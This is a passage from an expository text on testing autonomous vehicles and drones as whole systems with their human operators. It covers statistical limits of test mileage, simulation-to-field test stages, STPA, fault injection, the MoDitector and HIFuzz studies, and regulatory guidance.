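Operators' behavior is harder to specify. Engineers could specify that an operator takes control within three seconds of an alert, but her attention depends on how the machine has behaved, so the assumptions would have to cover all of its recent behavior. An explicit requirement also doesn't guarantee that operators will comply, since some of Uber's operators broke a clear ban on phones.

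Engineers can design the system to rely less on people. If a car pulls over safely by itself whenever no one answers within ten seconds, its safety while it waits no longer depends on how quickly anyone answers. This doesn't protect against a quick answer that is wrong, like the one about the school bus in Austin.

### Why driving the whole system is not enough either

The number of trials limits what testers can learn from tests of the complete vehicle, which critics of contracts might consider the only tests that count. Suppose a vehicle fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

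In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND estimated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A manufacturer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do better. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

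Large fleets have shortened the time needed to cover the distance. Three thousand taxis that each drive 150 miles a day would do it in about 20 months. But those taxis carry passengers among other road users, so the company gets the evidence only after putting the public at risk.

Good vehicles would also often fail this test. A car exactly twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only about a 22 per cent chance of having none. After one death, the manufacturer needs about 435 million miles in total to reach the same conclusion. Counting all reported crashes instead would take about 1.6 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock, because crashes are far more common than deaths. However, a car that has fewer crashes overall could still have more fatal ones.

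Proving safety this way is even less feasible in aviation. Certification rules commonly require a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 34 years of continuous flying by ten thousand aircraft.

These figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble future use. A million miles driven in sunny Phoenix are weak evidence about driving in Boston snow. When San Francisco lost power, a thousand cars met the same problem on the same afternoon, and the formula would have counted them as a thousand independent trials. A test of the whole vehicle therefore depends on premise B as much as a test of its brake does.

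Random trials can miss failures even in simulation. In a second case, Lin and colleagues studied a rover that steers around obstacles in the dark while its estimate of its own position gets worse. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. These runs missed many unsafe states that the mathematical analysis had identified. For several of the missed states, the analysis also produced a specific sequence of errors that ends in a collision, though some of these sequences may be too unlikely for a real rover ever to encounter.

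Finally, if a manufacturer replaces the prediction software after 270 million miles, statistics alone do not justify crediting the new version with the old version's record. Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after such a change.

A company that wants to keep counting the miles it drove before a software change has to argue that the change cannot affect the rest of the vehicle. This argument is about interfaces, and contracts can make it precise. If the new software meets the same contract as the old, every proof that relied on that contract still holds. Waymo would have needed a contract limiting when its prediction software may report that a stopped car is in a school bus's way. For hazards that no contract covers, the company has to start counting miles again from zero.

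## How to test the whole system with its operators

No manufacturer can drive enough miles to prove a vehicle safe before releasing it, and contracts cover only the hazards somebody thought to write down. Engineers therefore also run a series of tests, replacing stand-ins with real parts a few at a time.

### From simulation to public roads

| Test | What is real | What is still a stand-in | What it helps to check |
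|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | The programs, running together | Sensors, computer, vehicle and street | Whether the programs cause harm together (C) |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The on-board computer, sometimes the brakes or steering | Sensor signals, street and the vehicle's motion | Timing and connections between hardware and software (B and C) |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The moving vehicle | Everything the sensors detect | Physical couplings, such as braking and delays (C) |
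| Mixed reality | The vehicle, its sensors and most of the scene | Selected objects, such as pedestrians | What perception receives (B), and C |
| Field trial | Everything physical | Testers' choice of place, weather and staff | B and C, and D in part |
| Staged release | Everything, in ordinary service | A small fleet in place of a large one | B, C and D |

In a software simulation, the shuttle's perception, planning and control programs run together on a simulated street. Each program receives the others' real output, including their mistakes, and engineers can run thousands of these tests overnight. But the simulated brakes are only as accurate as their author's knowledge of brakes.

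A hardware-in-the-loop test adds the computer that will travel in the shuttle. If the computer reads the wheel speed every 10 milliseconds, the simulator must supply a new value that often. This test could show that the computer slows down on a crowded street, the problem that made the shuttle weave in the earlier example.

In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the shuttle drives around an empty track while a tracking system reports its position to a simulator. The simulator generates the images a camera would record on a busy street, and the software steers by them. The brakes, tyres and delays are real, but when the shuttle's nose dips, the images tilt only if the tracking system measures the dip and the simulator applies it.

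Mixed reality testing uses the real camera and adds a few objects to its images. The shuttle has to brake for a virtual pedestrian, so nobody gets hurt if it fails to stop.

A field trial removes the remaining physical stand-ins, but testers still choose where and when to drive. In a staged release, a company puts a few vehicles into service, watches how they and their operators behave, and then adds more. A release of fifty cars will not reveal the backlog of requests to remote staff that a thousand cars cause in a blackout. The company can test for that backlog separately by sending the staff recorded requests at the rate a thousand cars would produce.

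Engineers can add an operator at any of these stages. The shuttle's operator can answer requests from a simulated vehicle on her usual screen, so engineers can test premise D before a field trial. However, a simulation can't easily reproduce real danger or several months of uneventful work.

### One small car, four kinds of test

Each real element added to a test costs money, so engineers need to know which ones change the result. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared software simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and real driving, using a small model car and a simulated copy of it. The study did not include a hardware-in-the-loop stage.

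The car had a camera and a sensor that measures distance with light. The researchers tested two driving systems. The first was a neural network that they had trained on real laps of the track to steer using camera images. The second was modular, with separate programs to detect obstacles using the distance sensor, plan a path and follow it.

Neither system failed in any kind of test on an easy course with obstacles on the straights. The researchers then put one obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and later moved the car to an unfamiliar room. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

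| System and course | Real driving | Software simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

In simulation, the neural network failed on a course that it could drive in reality, and passed in a room where in reality it could not drive. Because the simulation was wrong in both directions, engineers can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed safety margin to simulated results.

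The researchers also measured how far each path strayed from the real one. For the neural network on the hard course, the deviation was 3.25 metres in simulation, 3.55 metres with vehicle-in-the-loop and 0.30 metres with mixed reality, on a track about 4 metres wide. Adding the real car did not help because the network was still receiving simulated images.

On a scale where 1 means two images have identical structure, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The average error in the distance readings fell from about 11 centimetres in simulation to 4 in mixed reality.

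The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Given the same steering commands, it turned in circles with an average radius of 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car needed 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 to the left. The simulation did not model this asymmetry. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed the error because it uses the same physical car, but its braking-distance error was 5 centimetres, compared with 2 in simulation. The study also reports that, on the same throttle commands, the simulated car travelled 30 per cent farther than the real one but at a much lower average speed. Those two figures are hard to reconcile if the runs lasted equally long, so the steering results are better evidence.

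To find out which difference mattered more, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles on the hard course. The system then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. The failures in the real runs had come from perception, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor readings were cleaner than the real ones.

Mixed reality matched real driving best, but some of what the car sees is still simulated. When the researchers drew two obstacles into the camera's view, the drawn boxes overlapped well with the real positions at 40 centimetres (0.75, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly at 160 centimetres (0.29). A faster car would need better alignment because it has to react to objects farther away.

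The samples were small. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 16 to 84 per cent, so the exact match between mixed reality and real driving is partly luck. The simulator's pictures were not photorealistic, and a better simulator might have narrowed the gap. The driving software ran on a workstation in every kind of test, so the study does not show how running it on the car's own computer would have changed the results. No operator took part in the tests.

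### Choosing which tests to run

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using simulation for early, broad coverage and then repeating the critical cases with a real vehicle. This saves money, but it depends on simulation showing which cases are critical. The modular system never failed the hard course in simulation, but the real car failed half its runs there. A team that repeated only simulated failures would have skipped that course. The team should also repeat some of the simulated passes, particularly those that depend on a part the simulator is known to imitate badly.

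Testers can choose cases by covering every pair of conditions, as in the 121 runs described earlier, or by starting from past incidents. They can also let a program draw the lighting, weather, terrain and sensor noise at random, as the Department of Defense recommends in its 2025 guidebook. Random draws produce combinations that nobody would have thought of, but only within ranges that people set. Draws from Ariane 4's range of speeds would still have missed Ariane 5's fault.

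A search uses each result to choose the next test. If the simulated shuttle passes a metre from a cyclist, the program makes the cyclist a little faster and tries again, keeping the changes that bring the two closer together. Searches find collisions much faster than random tests do, so the share of searched tests that end in a collision is not an estimate of how often the shuttle would collide in service.

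### Working through one unsafe approval

Random draws and searches vary the conditions that testers have already put into the simulator. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) helps testers find what else to test. It applies Leveson's idea that safety is a matter of control. She and John Thomas set out its four steps in a 2018 handbook. The shuttle's request to go around a parked van is a small example of where the method applies.

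1. The analysts name the losses and hazards. Here the loss is an injury to a road user, and the hazard is that the shuttle enters a stretch of road that someone else is using.
2. They draw who controls what. The operator sends approvals to the planning software, which commands the steering and brakes. The camera sends video back to her and to the perception software.
3. They take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe: if it is missing, if someone gives it at all, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. One answer is that the operator approves the path after a cyclist has started to ride through the gap.
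4. They ask how that could happen, including when nothing has broken.

The last step produces the most useful material. The video may take 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, she may study it for 5 seconds, and her answer may take another 0.2 seconds to return. In those 5.4 seconds, a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 27 metres, so a cyclist who was far away when the camera recorded the scene may be beside the van when the answer arrives. The van may also hide the cyclist from the camera. Or the operator may rely on the shuttle to check the lane again before it moves, while the planning software treats her approval as proof that the lane is clear.

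The analysts can use these scenarios to write a constraint that the shuttle must check the lane at the moment it moves off and must discard any approval based on a picture more than a few seconds old. They can also design a test in which a real operator approves the path and a simulated cyclist enters the gap just after the last picture the operator had time to study. A test with a scripted operator who answers correctly within a fixed time would never produce this case.

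The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study, by Bowers and Thomas, of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the aircraft had gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but before its test flights, a team of experts applied STPA and found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the person and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe may itself have been unsafe.

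The case study does not show how many of those issues would have caused an accident, or whether the same experts would have found as many in the same time with a different method. The department also warns that STPA does not directly estimate how likely a hazard is, and that the quality of the results depends heavily on who does the analysis. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that a leg sensor reacts to jolts will not include the jolt in a scenario.

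### Injecting faults

Once analysts suspect a weakness, testers can try to trigger it through fault injection. They introduce a fault into the running system, such as a false reading, a late message or a dead sensor, and watch how the rest of the system responds.

The results of a test depend heavily on where the fault is injected. In Boeing's 737 MAX test, engineers moved the simulated stabilizer directly. If they had injected a false reading at the sensor, in a simulator that modelled the aircraft's warning systems, it would also have set off the other alerts. A fault injected near its source spreads through whatever couplings the assembled system has, including ones the testers don't know about.

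The type of fault tested matters too, as Mars Polar Lander's engineers found after testing a touchdown sensor that was stuck on but not one that gave a brief false signal.

Fault injection also shows how much a module's errors affect the whole vehicle. In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took 100 simulated drives that had gone well and disturbed the output of one module at a time. Small errors, such as shifting points on a predicted path by up to 0.1 metres, caused a system failure in only 1 to 3 per cent of runs, and moderate errors in at most 17 per cent. The largest errors caused failures in about 19 per cent of runs for perception, 31 per cent for planning and 45 per cent for prediction. A driving system can therefore keep working despite many of its modules' errors, and a module can score poorly in its own test without making the vehicle dangerous.

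But these errors were random, so some may have cancelled out, as in the half-degree example. The experiment may therefore understate the harm from a module with a consistent bias.

### Searching for one module's failures

Unlike a failed test of a single part, a collision in a whole-system test usually doesn't show which part to repair. Wang and colleagues ran two existing search programs on a modular driving system. They could not trace the failure to a single module in 47 of the 98 collisions one program found and 190 of the 265 the other found, typically because several modules had made errors.

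Their own program, MoDitector, searches for collisions of the whole simulated vehicle that come from one module the tester has chosen. It changes the weather and the movements of other vehicles, runs the scenario, and scores it by

score = (chosen module's error − average error of the other modules) − closest distance to a collision

The program sums the two error terms over the last half-second of the run. A high score means the chosen module is doing badly, the others are doing well, and the car is close to hitting something. The program is more likely to use high-scoring scenarios as starting points for the next ones.

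To make this work, the researchers had to judge each module separately inside the running system. They compared the perception module's output with the true positions of objects. To avoid counting perception errors against the prediction module, they shifted the correct prediction by the same amount as the perception error. They counted a planning error if the planned path ran into an object where the earlier modules predicted it would be, and a control error if the car did not follow its plan.

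In three-hour searches, MoDitector found on average 216.7 collisions traceable to a chosen module, across four modules and four driving situations. The best of three other methods found 79.0. Each scenario took about three minutes to simulate, so a search could try only about 60, which made choosing them well very important.

To check whether the program had identified the faulty module, the researchers corrected that module's output and ran each scenario again. This prevented about 89 per cent of the collisions attributed to perception and prediction, and all of those attributed to planning and control. The planning and control result is weak evidence, though, because the "correct" output was to brake at once, which prevents many collisions whatever their cause.

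MoDitector keeps the main benefit of separate tests while using inputs from the rest of the system. But it discards every collision in which more than one module erred. It also cannot report a collision in which no module exceeded its error limit, which would be an interaction failure in the strict sense. A team that used only MoDitector would get a useful list of repairs but no evidence about premise C. The program also does not include an operator.

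### HIFuzz: people, drones and deliberate mistakes

In spring 2023, a team developing drones for search and rescue watched one of them cross a geofence, a virtual boundary, and climb to 734 feet (224 metres), far above the legal limit of 400 feet. The drone was flying itself under the supervision of a remote pilot, who had not set what it should do at the boundary, had left the throttle slightly above neutral, and took over too late.

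The team thought it short-sighted to blame the pilot. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) describes the method they built to find out which human mistakes their system could not tolerate. The method adapts fuzz testing, which feeds software many varied inputs to try to make it fail. Here the inputs are actions a pilot might take with the controls, at good moments and bad ones. The researchers started from two real incidents in their records, the geofence breach and a pilot's clumsy takeover from the autopilot.

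At the first level, everything is simulated. A program imitates the pilot by sending the flight controller the messages that a handheld transmitter would send. Combining flight modes, throttle positions, wind, geofence settings and pilot actions gave about 160,000 possible tests, even without varying the exact timing. The team ran 700 of them and marked a flight as abnormal if, for instance, it went too high or failed to finish its mission.

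To decide which tests were worth a person's time, the researchers had a program sort the results into nine groups of similar cases. They took the most typical abnormal flight from each group that had one, then looked for unusual cases near the groups' edges. This took about an hour and produced 29 tests.

At the second level, people replace the simulated pilot. Two members of the team ran the 29 tests on a simulated drone, using a real transmitter. An app told the pilot what to do and when. Four researchers reviewed the results and judged 19 of them problematic. They disagreed at first about 12 of the 29, because "abnormal" was hard to define. In three tests, for example, the pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors. The drone landed at once in one test and flew back to its launch point in another. In the third, it resisted the pilot's control and crashed.

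That struggle revealed a weakness the team had not known about. The drone's autopilot did not detect that the pilot had intervened, so it kept correcting the pilot's actions. Chambers and colleagues liken this to the 737 MAX accidents. They also found that a switch on the transmitter let the pilot select a mode in which the drone stopped responding to the transmitter.

The most instructive repair concerned take-off. By default, the flight controller required the pilot to hold the throttle fully down to arm the drone (make its motors ready to start). But if the pilot has to take over in the air with the throttle down, the drone drops. The team had therefore told pilots to move the throttle to neutral during take-off. Pilots almost always remembered, but they often left it slightly off neutral, and they told the researchers that supervising several drones at take-off was stressful.

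Reminding the operators would not have helped, because they were already trying to do the right thing. The team therefore reprogrammed arming and take-off so that the throttle could start in neutral, and added an alert if the throttle was out of position after take-off. The arming rule and the need for neutral in flight were both sensible, but together they were dangerous because they required a busy operator to move the throttle at a critical moment.

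The third level uses real drones outdoors, after a safety review. So far, the team has used it to confirm repairs, not to find new faults. The paper says in one place that one repair was tested this way and in another that two were. The team also has reason to value field tests because a fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs for several months had never appeared in the simulator.

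So each level of testing served a different purpose, though the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. With a simulated pilot, the team could run hundreds of tests that no person would have had time for, but they had to imagine how a real pilot would see and respond to each flight. Tests with people showed which odd flights mattered to a pilot. But the explanation for the throttle mistakes came largely from experience in the field.

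HIFuzz also tests only part of premise D. The pilots made each mistake when the app prompted them, so the results show what the drone does after a mistake, but not how often pilots would make it or whether they would notice and recover. The pilots were two of the system's own developers, who know far more about it than most users will. The researchers plan to let people respond freely in later tests, and to add a hardware-in-the-loop stage by connecting a physical flight controller to the simulation.

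### What official guidance asks for

In its guidebook, the Department of Defense says testers can examine an AI component on its own first, but must then test it inside the complete system under realistic conditions. It advises them to cover handovers between person and machine, and situations in which the machine relies on a person to step in and nobody does. It also recommends measuring how stress, workload and fatigue affect the human-machine team, but admits that its measures of such teams are still immature.

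All of this is advice, because the guidebook states that it is "not a directive". Directive 3000.09 does bind the department, but it covers only weapon systems. It requires realistic tests of the system, including analysis of any unexpected behaviour that emerges. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, and some changes may require a new test of the whole system. The testing requirements that the guidebook quotes do not specify how many operators must take part or who they should be.

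UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, was the first binding international rule for cars that drive themselves in some conditions. Countries that apply it require integrated tests on a track and in real traffic before they approve a car. The regulation also specifies how the car must ask its driver to take over and what it must do if the driver does not respond. It does not require a trial with a sample of ordinary drivers, so the approval process examines premise D less closely than it examines the vehicle.

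Medical device testing is a better model for testing with people. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends testing the final design in realistic conditions with at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group. Participants should use the device as naturally as possible, without help from the tester, and should not normally be the manufacturer's own employees. By that standard, the second level of HIFuzz would be an early development test. The guidance does not legally bind manufacturers.

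### Danger, small samples and being watched

More realistic tests can do more harm. The Department of Defense points out that when a machine acts without continuous human control, responsibility for safety shifts from its user to its designers, developers and testers. Testing the parts separately is still the right way to begin. Testers can then try the most dangerous cases in simulation or mixed reality and keep field trials for cases where a failure would be survivable. Simulation is less realistic, though, because the pilot knows that nothing will really crash.

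Testing with people is also expensive, so samples are small. If all 15 participants use a device without making a certain mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent, by the 3/n rule. A trial of this size can find a confusing button that troubles a third of users, but not a mistake that one operator in a thousand makes. Running more tests with the same few people does not solve this. If two pilots fly 15 tests each, the results still cover only two people, who also get better with practice.

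Operators are likely to take more care when they know someone is watching. Uber's operator in Tempe would probably have watched the road if a researcher had been in the back seat, and the trial would have shown an attentive operator. Testers can reduce this effect by observing ordinary shifts long enough for people to return to their habits. They can also put a rare event into a simulator session that otherwise looks like routine work, though an operator who has seen one such event will expect another.

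For this reason, some evidence about operators can come only from service. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1,000 cars sends its remote staff 40 requests a minute, or 57,600 a day. Suppose a second agent reviews a random 1 per cent of the answers, using the same video. If the staff give 1 wrong answer in 1,000, the reviewers should find about four a week. The company could then notice within a few weeks if the rate rose to 1 in 200, as it did when the agents in the example hurried. The staff would know that reviews happen but not which answers will be checked, so they would give each answer roughly the care they would have given it anyway. The company would still learn little about how staff handle a blackout until one occurs, and a reviewer who sees the same poor picture may make the same mistake.
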